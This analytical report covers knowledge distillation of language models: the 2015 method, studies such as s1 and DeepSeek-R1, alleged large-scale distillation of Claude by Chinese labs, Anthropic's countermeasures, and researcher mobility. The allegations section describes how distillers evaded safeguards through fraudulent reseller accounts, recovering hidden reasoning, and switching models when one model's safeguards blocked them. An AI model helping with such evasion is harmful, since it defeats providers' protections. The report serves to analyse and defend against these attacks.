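In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to transfer what a large "teacher" network had learned to a small "student" network that needed less computation to run. They noticed that ordinary training labels leave out useful information. A picture of a handwritten 2 is labeled only as a 2, but a trained teacher also gives a probability to every wrong answer. Those probabilities show that this particular 2 looks a little like a 3 and hardly at all like a 7.

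A network computes a raw score z for each possible answer and turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T).

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Suppose the scores for 2, 3 and 7 are 10, 4 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities are 99.7, 0.25 and 0.01 per cent, and those of the wrong answers are too small to influence the student. At a temperature of 5 the probabilities are 68, 21 and 11 per cent. The order is the same, but the student can now learn from all three probabilities.

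The student's training then minimises

L = −T² Σ p_i log q_i − λ log q_c.

Here p_i and q_i are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at the same high temperature T, and q_c is the student's probability for the correct answer at a temperature of 1. The first term is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The second rewards correct answers, and Hinton and his co-authors got the best results when its weight, λ, was low. Raising the temperature weakens the first term's effect on training by a factor of about T², so the formula multiplies that term by T².

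On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors, and a small network trained only on labels made 146. When the small network also learned from the large one, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. After they corrected a single number that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits.

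### What an outsider can use

A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, and repeats the process for the next token. Companies that sell access to a model generally show customers only the tokens it picked. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in a newsletter on AI research, points out that this rules out the 2015 method. Outsiders instead treat the teacher's text as training data. For a question x and a teacher's answer made up of tokens y_1, y_2 and so on, the student minimises

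L = −Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)),

which is the same prediction task as in pre-training. Averaged over a very large number of answers sampled at a temperature of 1, this equals the loss from matching the teacher's full probabilities at that temperature. The outsider therefore has the same target as the insider but noisier information about it, and needs more examples.

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, described distillation today as mainly a way to produce training data. Toner, who heads a policy research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, said distillation lets a developer speed up or skip parts of training but does not copy the whole model, which someone who stole the weights could do.

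A seller can also hide the reasoning trace. A student model trained only on final answers to hard problems learns little about how to reach them. Google at first showed customers the traces of its Gemini models and then hid them, probably because it feared distillation, according to Interconnects. R1 writes out its reasoning in full, which is one reason so many of the experiments use it as the teacher.

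### The early failure

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), the best-known early study, reported discouraging results from attempts to make open models such as Meta's LLaMA imitate ChatGPT. The imitating models picked up ChatGPT's style and followed instructions better, and people hired to compare the answers had trouble seeing the difference. But the models fell short on facts, programming and problem solving. The paper concluded that a company could protect its lead by pre-training a stronger base model, but that a rival with an equally good base model could easily copy a product's behaviour.

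Since then, imitators have gained much better base models, and teacher models have begun to write out long reasoning, so their text now contains methods as well as conclusions. DeepSeek's experiments suggest that the base model matters a lot. It trained six student models on the same 800,000 examples generated with R1. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 per cent, and one with 32 billion scored 72.6. The largest, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, scored 70.0, so size alone did not determine the scores.

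### Distillation against reinforcement learning

*DeepSeek-R1* also includes a controlled comparison of two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba. DeepSeek trained one only on the text of the 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning, and the other with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. The table gives their scores in per cent, with R1's own for reference.

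| Benchmark | Subject | Reinforcement learning only | Trained on R1's answers | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | Short programming problems | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled copy outscored the other copy on all four tests. It closed 78 per cent of the gap between the other copy and R1 on AIME, but only 43 per cent on GPQA, which depends more on knowledge.

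The comparison uses the same starting model and tests but doesn't control for the training questions or compute. It also leaves out the cost of making R1, which is about twenty times the size of the student. It therefore shows that distillation is a cheap way to pass on an ability that someone has already paid to develop. DeepSeek drew much the same conclusion, writing that further progress might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

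DeepSeek was also distilling its own model, so it could read every reasoning trace, choose its examples freely and ask as many questions as it liked. Anyone who downloads R1 can do the same, but a developer who wants to learn from Claude or GPT has to get around hidden traces and blocked accounts.

### How many examples a student needs

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) put 59,000 questions to a Gemini model through Google's paid interface, while the model still showed its reasoning, and kept 1,000 answers that were varied, difficult and well formatted. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these answers, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. Qwen's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent, compared with 60.0 per cent for Gemini.

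Training on 1,000 examples picked at random gave much worse results, and training on all 59,000 gave hardly better results than the chosen 1,000. Only 54 per cent of the chosen answers were correct, so the student model seems to have learned mainly from how Gemini worked through problems.

Muennighoff and colleagues raised the score further, to 56.7 per cent, by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop thinking. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) disputes what this trick shows, finding that the link between longer thinking and higher scores comes mostly from cutting the model's thinking short at the low end, and that the link also appears in models without distillation. The rise to 50.0 did not depend on the trick. The test has only 30 problems, so the scores of 50.0, 56.7 and 60.0 per cent represent 15, 17 and 18 correct answers.

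The Qwen model in that experiment had already been through post-training, which may have given it a head start. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, used the base model instead and averaged its scores over 32 runs. They asked R1 to solve all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and trained the base model on the answers without removing the wrong ones, about one in seven. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.8 to 61.2 per cent. Other groups had used reinforcement learning to train three models from the same base, on 8,000 to 57,000 problems each, and the best of these scored 50.6 per cent.

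This student model had been trained on past problems from the same competition, although some rivals had trained on part of them too. On science questions, it led the best rival by only 2 points. Its AIME answers were twelve times as long as the base model's, so each took more computation to produce. In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) present the 920-example result more modestly, as a case study.

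A thousand examples seem to be enough to get a good base model to reason at length, but they do not make it as good as a strong teacher. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) describes models trained on much larger collections. Those trained on 1.4 million examples beat DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student on every mathematics test, and one trained on 3.2 million solutions won a prize in the AI Mathematical Olympiad.

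Very small students gain less, even from a lot of data. The Hindustan Times cites a July 2026 study in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, in which a small DeepSeek model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to only 45.8 per cent after training on 800,000 examples. The description matches the students that DeepSeek released with R1, so this is probably a new measurement of an old model. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that small models learn better from shorter and simpler reasoning, or from a mixture of short and long, than from a strong teacher's long reasoning alone.

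### New abilities or better odds

A higher score can mean that a student solves new problems, or that it succeeds more often on problems it could already solve now and then. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, separated the two by giving each model 256 attempts at every question. If a model solves a question with probability p on one attempt, it succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability

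1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that answers a question correctly only 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A question that a model fails on all 256 attempts is therefore probably beyond it.

A base model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 17 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems at least once, and doubling the number of attempts added none. DeepSeek's student, a model of the same size trained on a stronger model's answers, solved 21. Kim and colleagues then trained another student on a stronger model's answers, but only to questions that the base model had solved at least once. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60 to 68 per cent, but the base model caught up when given enough attempts.

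They conclude that distillation extends what a student model can do only when the teacher's answers contain knowledge the student lacked. That is plausible, but DeepSeek's student had a different teacher and more than 25 times as many examples, so the amount of data could explain part of the difference.

Reinforcement learning alone also failed to extend the range of the small models in this study. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports the same contrast between reinforcement learning and training on a teacher's answers for models with 7 billion parameters. If the contrast holds generally, a teacher's answers give a follower something it cannot easily get from reinforcement learning alone. Researchers still disagree, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which longer and more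 carefully controlled reinforcement learning did extend a model's range.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

All six of DeepSeek's student models scored below R1 on every test it reported. Their much smaller size may be enough to explain this. Kim and colleagues removed the size difference by training a small base model on answers from a copy of itself that had been through reinforcement learning. The student scored 74.2 per cent on new questions, about the same as the teacher's 74.8.

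None of these students was then trained with reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek expected could improve its own students substantially. The closest test is R1 itself, which learned from the answers of its predecessor, R1-Zero, before its own reinforcement learning. R1 beat R1-Zero by 16 points on LiveCodeBench and by 2 on AIME 2024, but did 4 points worse on GPQA Diamond and 9 points worse on a Chinese mathematics competition. A student can evidently surpass its teacher in some subjects, but R1 also had help from V3 and from human annotators, so its gains cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

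People in the industry disagree about whether a student model can overtake its teacher. Interconnects argues that it can, and that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet probably once moved ahead of the larger Opus partly by learning from it. ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming told his staff in July 2026 that distillation could keep closing the gap but was unlikely to let the company surpass the frontier, according to a Chinese blog's paraphrase quoted in the Hindustan Times.

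The two views are compatible if the student's own reinforcement learning is what takes it past the teacher. That training requires the student's own attempts at each task, which another model's answers cannot replace, and producing those attempts takes most of the compute. A developer short of chips can therefore use distillation to save compute at the start, but still needs the usual amount for the rest of the training.

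A newer method, on-policy distillation, lies between the two. The student writes the answer and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns at each token. *Fast and Effective On-Policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) found that training on only the opening part of each answer worked as well and cut the training compute by a factor of 2 to 40. The method requires the teacher's probabilities for text the teacher did not write, which are easy to get with open weights but difficult to get through a commercial interface. It is therefore more useful for learning from DeepSeek's models than from Anthropic's.

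### From small students to frontier models

Apart from R1, the largest student in these experiments had 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion. A larger model may get more out of the same examples, as DeepSeek's larger Qwen students did, but it may also have less left to learn from them.

Competition mathematics also suits distillation unusually well. *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (2025) compared 27 kinds of task and found that distillation helped most with complex mathematical calculation. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model scored three times as high as OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but only half as high on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and it would be a poor general replacement for GPT-4o.

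Training a general assistant also takes far more text. The 920 answers from R1 came to perhaps 13 million tokens, if they were about as long as the student's own. Olmo 3, an American open model, used 20 billion tokens at the same stage of training, around 1,500 times as many. More text does not always help, and according to Interconnects, researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs make a student worse for no obvious reason.

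Long tasks are even harder to learn by imitation, because small differences in reliability compound. Suppose a teacher gets each step of a task right 99.5 per cent of the time, its student manages 99 per cent, and one mistake ruins the result. The teacher would complete 95 per cent of ten-step tasks and the student 90 per cent, but with 200 steps those rates would fall to 37 and 13 per cent. A student trained only on the teacher's text also gets little practice at recovering from mistakes that the teacher would not have made. Reinforcement learning provides that practice, but it uses the compute that distillation was supposed to save.

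## What American developers report about distillation by Chinese labs

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reported *adversarial distillation*, the distillation of a company's model against that company's terms. Anthropic counted about 190 million exchanges (each a request and the model's reply) with its Claude models between March and July 2026 that it attributes to five Chinese companies. DeepSeek trained R1 on 800,000 examples, so collection on this scale could matter even to a frontier model. But most of the evidence is in the American companies' own records, and outsiders can check very little of it.

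### The disclosures of February 2026

OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025. In February 2026 it told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek and others were using "obfuscated" methods to "free-ride" on its investments, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). Google published a threat report on adversarial distillation in 2026.

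In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of such accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, mostly about programming and using software tools. Moonshot's 3.4 million also covered data analysis, images and controlling computers.

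DeepSeek sent far fewer requests, just over 150,000. Some asked Claude for reasoning, and others asked it to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would satisfy Chinese censors. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, especially for tasks that no program can check.

Anthropic says it identified DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax with "high confidence" from network addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. These data led it to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training, and compared the traffic with MiniMax's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly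 half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch to new models, so the identification depends mainly on the technical data, which Anthropic has not published.

In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the Chinese companies' gains "meaningful" and "substantial," but the company could not say precisely how large they were.

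### The September report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, names seven Chinese developers. It repeats the charge against the three accused earlier and adds Alibaba, Z.ai, Xiaomi and SenseTime. The table shows its figures for five of the seven, with daily averages because the periods differ in length. The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that the activity lasted the full three months.

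| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Main uses, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | 151 million | 1.6 million | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | May–July | 23 million | 250,000 | Reasoning traces, answering its own customers |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 | Reasoning traces, answering its own customers |
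| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 | Reasoning traces, cleaning and grading data |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 | Reworking its users' coding sessions, grading data |

Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. On average, each account had about one exchange every 100 seconds, day and night, so software must have sent most of them. Automated traffic is not necessarily distillation, because programming agents also send requests continuously, and Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude for its own research and engineering. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) had reported a much lower count in June.

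Anthropic says Alibaba used the reasoning it collected to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. But Qwen 3.6 Plus came out in March, and the count of 151 million exchanges starts in May. If Anthropic is right, Alibaba either collected other data earlier or used the later data to update those models.

One accusation is that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Both companies kept exchanges for training and found a way to recover Claude's full reasoning, which customers normally see only in summary. The forwarded material included passwords for a Russian government database and surveillance data from a user who probably belonged to the Chinese military.

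Forwarding could also distort measurements of the gap, since an evaluator who tested a Chinese model through its developer's website might have unknowingly scored Claude. Anthropic doesn't allege that this happened. Evaluators can rule it out by running the published weights on their own computers.

Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai also collected solutions to hacking puzzles from another American company's best model and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade them. It had tried Claude Fable first but gave up because of Fable's safeguards. If Anthropic's account is right, distillation may have contributed to GLM-5.3's skill at hacking.

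Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude and that MiniMax ran its own reseller through a shell company, but it gives no volumes for either. For a dating-app fraud, the same report lists web domains and a network address that other companies can look for in their own records, but it lists none for the distillation cases.

### How much such volumes could help

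It is hard to convert a number of exchanges into an amount of training data. If each exchange yielded 1,000 tokens of useful text, the February total would be about 16.5 billion tokens, less than the 20 billion that Olmo 3 used for training on examples. The September total would be 190 billion, more than nine times what Olmo 3 used.

But many exchanges are part of the same task, because a programming agent sends a new request after each step. If each task took 50 steps, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cover about 3 million tasks. Other exchanges were used to answer customers, grade work or clean data. Collecting more exchanges also doesn't guarantee a better model. Interconnects notes that a teacher model's outputs can make a student model worse.

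DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude look small compared with its training runs. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during reinforcement learning, so Claude could have graded less than 3 per cent of a run that size. A small model has learned to reason at length from fewer than a thousand answers, but DeepSeek's models could already do that.

Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in programming, tool use and reasoning from training on fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. It gives no figures and does not describe the student model. The claim is plausible for a small student model but less certain for one already close to Claude in ability.

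### Evidence from outside the companies

Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, backed the accusations on 8 September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies must have had information beyond Anthropic's September report, which does not mention StepFun.

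The advisory is a poor guide to which American model helped which Chinese one, even if its general charge is right. The agencies say that DeepSeek used twelve American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But the twelve include GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, seven months after R1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is newer still. The agencies may have counted later models such as V3.2 as versions of V3, but then the period they give is wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published. They also say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but the only attempt to distill Fable described in Anthropic's report, published two days later, was by Z.ai.

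The NSA, CISA and FBI also infer from the scale and sophistication of the activity that distillation is the "core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Billions of tokens are a tiny fraction of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3, but they could be a large part of the examples used in post-training. To show that distillation was the core, the agencies would need to know how good the models would have been without it.

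The models' behaviour is weaker evidence of distillation. The Hindustan Times reports that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. This can happen without distillation. The web is full of text written by chatbots, and some of it ended up in V3's training data. A model trained on such text can pick up ChatGPT's style and name even if its developer never queried ChatGPT for training data. Models trained for the same tasks may also give similar answers. And if Moonshot did forward Kimi users' requests to Claude, some of the answers that claimed to be from Claude really did come from it. Claude's full reasoning rarely appears on the web, so a resemblance to it would be much harder to explain without distillation.

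### Replies and interests

China's foreign ministry rejected the advisory the next day. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, said China's progress came from "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", and the ministry urged the United States not to make "unfounded accusations or smears", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. Mao's general denial did not address specific charges such as the forwarding of customers' requests. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to AP. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News in February either.

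Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, said on the day of the advisory that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". That goes too far, because a company that distils a rival's model can also do its own reinforcement learning.

Anthropic has an interest in accusing Chinese labs of distillation, because open Chinese models compete with Claude, often at much lower prices, and because Anthropic supports American export controls on chips. Anthropic argued in February that people wrongly took fast Chinese progress as proof that the controls were failing, when that progress depended "in significant part" on American models. It added that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so the controls also limit distillation. This second point is weaker than it sounds, since a company short of chips would use distillation mainly to save compute.

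The complaint is also open to a charge of hypocrisy. Fortune (2026) mentioned it alongside Anthropic's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. But the Hindustan Times reports that the defences Anthropic introduced in the autumn might reduce its revenue by 5 to 7 per cent. Anthropic would be unlikely to give up that much if it did not believe its own accusation.

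### Whether distillation is theft

The White House issued a memorandum in April 2026 about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities. That month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would provide for sanctions. The act was still a proposal in July, when *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argued against treating distillation as theft.

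A distiller collects a model's answers without breaking in to copy its weights or code. American law does not recognise an AI system as an author, so answers written without enough human input have no copyright. Trade secret law protects only information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and anyone with an account can obtain ordinary answers. Breaking a company's terms of service is not usually a crime. Sokhansanj thinks the fake accounts are a better legal target, because using them to get round a ban may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law. He also wants Congress or regulators to make it easier for AI companies to share information about such accounts without breaking competition law.

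Sokhansanj opposes giving companies new property rights over their models' answers. AI companies learned from other people's writing, open-source software and published research, and these rights would let them stop others from learning from their models. The rights would also hurt developers of small open models, who often rely on distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of making open models.

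Anthropic's September report appears to weaken two factual premises of Sokhansanj's essay. Sokhansanj suggested that distillation might matter little, because DeepSeek had built one of China's best models with only 150,000 exchanges. Anthropic has since attributed 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks to DeepSeek, about 80 times as many, though an unknown share came from forwarded customer requests. The 150,000 figure, from February, also left out whatever DeepSeek had taken from GPT, Gemini or Grok. Sokhansanj also wrote that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining a model's full private reasoning, and that the trade secret argument would be different if they could. Anthropic now says that Moonshot and DeepSeek obtained such reasoning.

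The case for pursuing fraudulent accounts doesn't depend on either premise. Sokhansanj also proposed that CAISI study how much distillation improves dangerous abilities and whether safeguards carry over to the student model, which would do more to settle the argument than another count of exchanges.

### The defences of autumn 2026

The security agencies advised American companies to check customers' identities more strictly. They also suggested secretly giving suspected distillers altered answers or a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). This would make stolen data less useful, but an honest customer under suspicion couldn't tell why the answers had become worse.

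On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. According to ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the main changes are limits on moving Claude's reasoning between accounts, automatic filters that block attempts to extract it, and penalties for persistent offenders (bans, usage limits and charges for blocked requests). Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts.

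Measures against distillation also affect legitimate customers. Anthropic says the filters wrongly block less than 0.1 per cent of legitimate traffic. If that rate applies to individual requests, a developer who sends a million could have up to 1,000 wrongly blocked. Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September, and several developers have had to change their software, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. To detect distillation, Anthropic also has to monitor closely what people do with Claude. Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* says that in March Anthropic secretly began checking for signs such as Chinese time zones, then withdrew the check after a researcher discovered it.

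The reported cut comes from Anthropic's internal evaluations, and the company says it does not know how long the defences will last. It can also measure only the harvesting it detects, so if distillers got better at hiding, the cut would look larger than it is.

Even if the cut is real, it might leave a useful amount of data. The figure refers to Claude's reasoning, but if exchanges fell by the same proportion, a 90 per cent cut would reduce 190 million exchanges to 19 million, more than the total that alarmed Anthropic in February. A 99 per cent cut would leave 1.9 million, over twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train R1.

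If the cut lasts, it will be a rough test of how much Chinese developers depend on Claude. If they depend on it heavily, models whose post-training began after the cut should lag further behind, especially in programming and long tasks, where the companies collected the most data. An unchanged lag would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that distillation had never mattered much or that developers had switched to stored data, another American model or the best open Chinese models. Z.ai had already turned to a different American company when Fable's safeguards hindered it. The test would be clearer if all the leading American companies blocked distillation at once. OpenAI has at least joined Anthropic in blocking the method of recovering hidden reasoning that came to light in August.

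The results of the defences will take time to appear. In late November, only six weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 18 points on the Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot could have collected its training data well before the defences took effect.

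## Evidence on the movement of researchers and the theft of secrets

Blocking distillation keeps rivals from training on a model's answers, but it doesn't protect what the model's developers know. Engineers at a frontier company know which experiments failed, how to prepare training data and how to keep thousands of chips working together, and companies publish little of this. A rival can get this knowledge legally by hiring people who have it, or illegally by stealing documents or the model itself. Career records suggest that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers have never worked or studied outside China, and that most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The main theft case to reach a verdict was against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. It concerned plans for AI data centres and did not involve any of the leading Chinese developers.

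### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a research catalogue that records the institutions authors have belonged to, to look up the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. In June 2026, the Hoover Institution, which published the study, released an update that added the papers on V3.2 and V4.

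| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers covered | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known institutions | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| At an American institution at some point | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

Most of the 49 people in the first study with American experience had spent little time in the United States. Thirty-one had spent one year there, and nine had spent five years or more.

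The newer percentages leave out 85 authors whose institutions are unknown. In the first study, the authors without this information had published very little and were probably junior. The share who never left China would be between 41 and 65 per cent, depending on how many of the 85 had worked only there.

OpenAlex also seems to confuse people who share a name. Its list of American institutions for DeepSeek's authors includes Pfizer, a cancer centre in Houston, Boston Children's Hospital and ORCID, an organisation that issues identification numbers to researchers. Most of these entries are probably mistaken matches, though a few AI engineers may have begun in medicine. Such mistakes would give people foreign careers they never had, so the true share who never left China is probably higher than the table suggests. They would also inflate those people's citation counts, which weakens the Hoover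 Institution's finding that the authors with American ties are the most accomplished.

The 197 people credited on the V3 report are not all researchers; 30 labelled data and 17 worked in business and compliance. The 31 people who appear on every paper are a better guide to the technical core, and they have more experience outside China. In the 2026 update, only ten of the 31 had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions.

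Zegart and Johnston describe the return of American-trained researchers as a "one-way knowledge transfer" to China. But a sample of DeepSeek's authors will make returning look more common than it is, because it leaves out researchers who stayed in the United States. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers go to the United States, 900 stay and 100 go home, 20 of them to DeepSeek. A study of DeepSeek's authors would find 20 people with American experience, all of whom had returned, even though 90% of the original group had stayed.

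### Who stayed in the United States

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) used a sample of 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, which accepts about a fifth of submissions. They found 100 Chinese researchers who were then at American institutions, using the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to origin. In 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

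That is a loss of about 2 per cent a year. If the 100 are typical of a larger group, the share of that group who stayed is probably between 79 and 92 per cent. Historically, about 90 per cent of Chinese students who came to the United States for a doctorate stayed long term, so years of political tension had little effect on this group.

However, the study measures general talent, so it cannot show how many of the 100 knew a frontier company's secrets. Of those who stayed, 40 are professors and only 41 work for companies, not all of which build frontier models.

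The United States has done less well at attracting new researchers. In the table, the figures for NeurIPS authors are from Sheehan and Zhuang, and the share of Chinese graduates at American organisations in 2022 is from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. All the figures originate in surveys by the Paulson Institute, an American think tank.

| Share of top AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
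|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | nearly half |
| Working at American institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| Chinese graduates among those at American institutions | 27% | 38% |

ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025), a think-tank report, concludes that the United States is becoming more dependent on Chinese researchers. The last row of the table supports this. But multiplying the last row by the second shows that Chinese graduates at American institutions made up about 16 per cent of all top researchers in both years. In 2019 the United States employed or was training 56 per cent of the top researchers with Chinese first degrees. That group then grew much larger, and the figures imply that the American share of it had fallen to about a third by 2022.

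China therefore gained researchers mainly because more of its graduates never left, and much less because people came back. This fits what the Hoover Institution found at DeepSeek. So even if every Chinese researcher in the United States stayed there, China could still build strong laboratories.

### Why one move can matter more than the average

Yang Zhilin was one of the ten people who went to Chinese institutions. He earned his first degree at Tsinghua University and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where he led several widely cited papers, and he founded Moonshot in China in 2023. Moonshot's models set four of the twelve Chinese records on the Epoch Capabilities Index from DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3. Counting people treats his departure the same as that of a colleague who left for a quiet professorship, but his clearly mattered more to the gap between the two countries.

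Yang's career is better evidence that training is valuable than that secrets leak, since he made his name at a university with published work. Someone who leaves a frontier company can give a new employer more specific help. A company can learn only a little about how a rival's product was made by studying it, but a new employee who saw the experiments behind it can immediately say which approach worked and teach it to hundreds of colleagues. This advantage fades as methods change, so a person who left two years ago is less useful than one who left last month.

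Career records miss most transfers of knowledge because they show where people worked and when, but not what they knew or whom they told. A researcher who never leaves California can describe a method to a former classmate in Beijing, and no dataset will record it. But a researcher who returns to China may have spent five years in the United States working on a subject of no use to a company like DeepSeek.

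Attempts to stop leaks can also push people to leave. Sheehan and Zhuang write that many high-profile cases against Chinese researchers in the United States collapsed on further investigation. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 per cent said they felt racially profiled by the American government. A policy that drives experienced people to China could send more knowledge there than it prevents from leaking.

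### The case of Linwei Ding

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's own AI chips, the network cards that connect its machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The department's list of stolen secrets does not include any model weights.

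Prosecutors said the Chinese start-up Rongshu offered Ding the job of chief technology officer while he was still at Google. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. A Zhisuan document mentioned Google's platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors also said Ding had an intern use his Google badge while Ding was in China, to make it look as if he was at the office.

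In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled earlier in the case that prosecutors did not have to prove Beijing had sponsored or coordinated the theft, according to Courthouse News.

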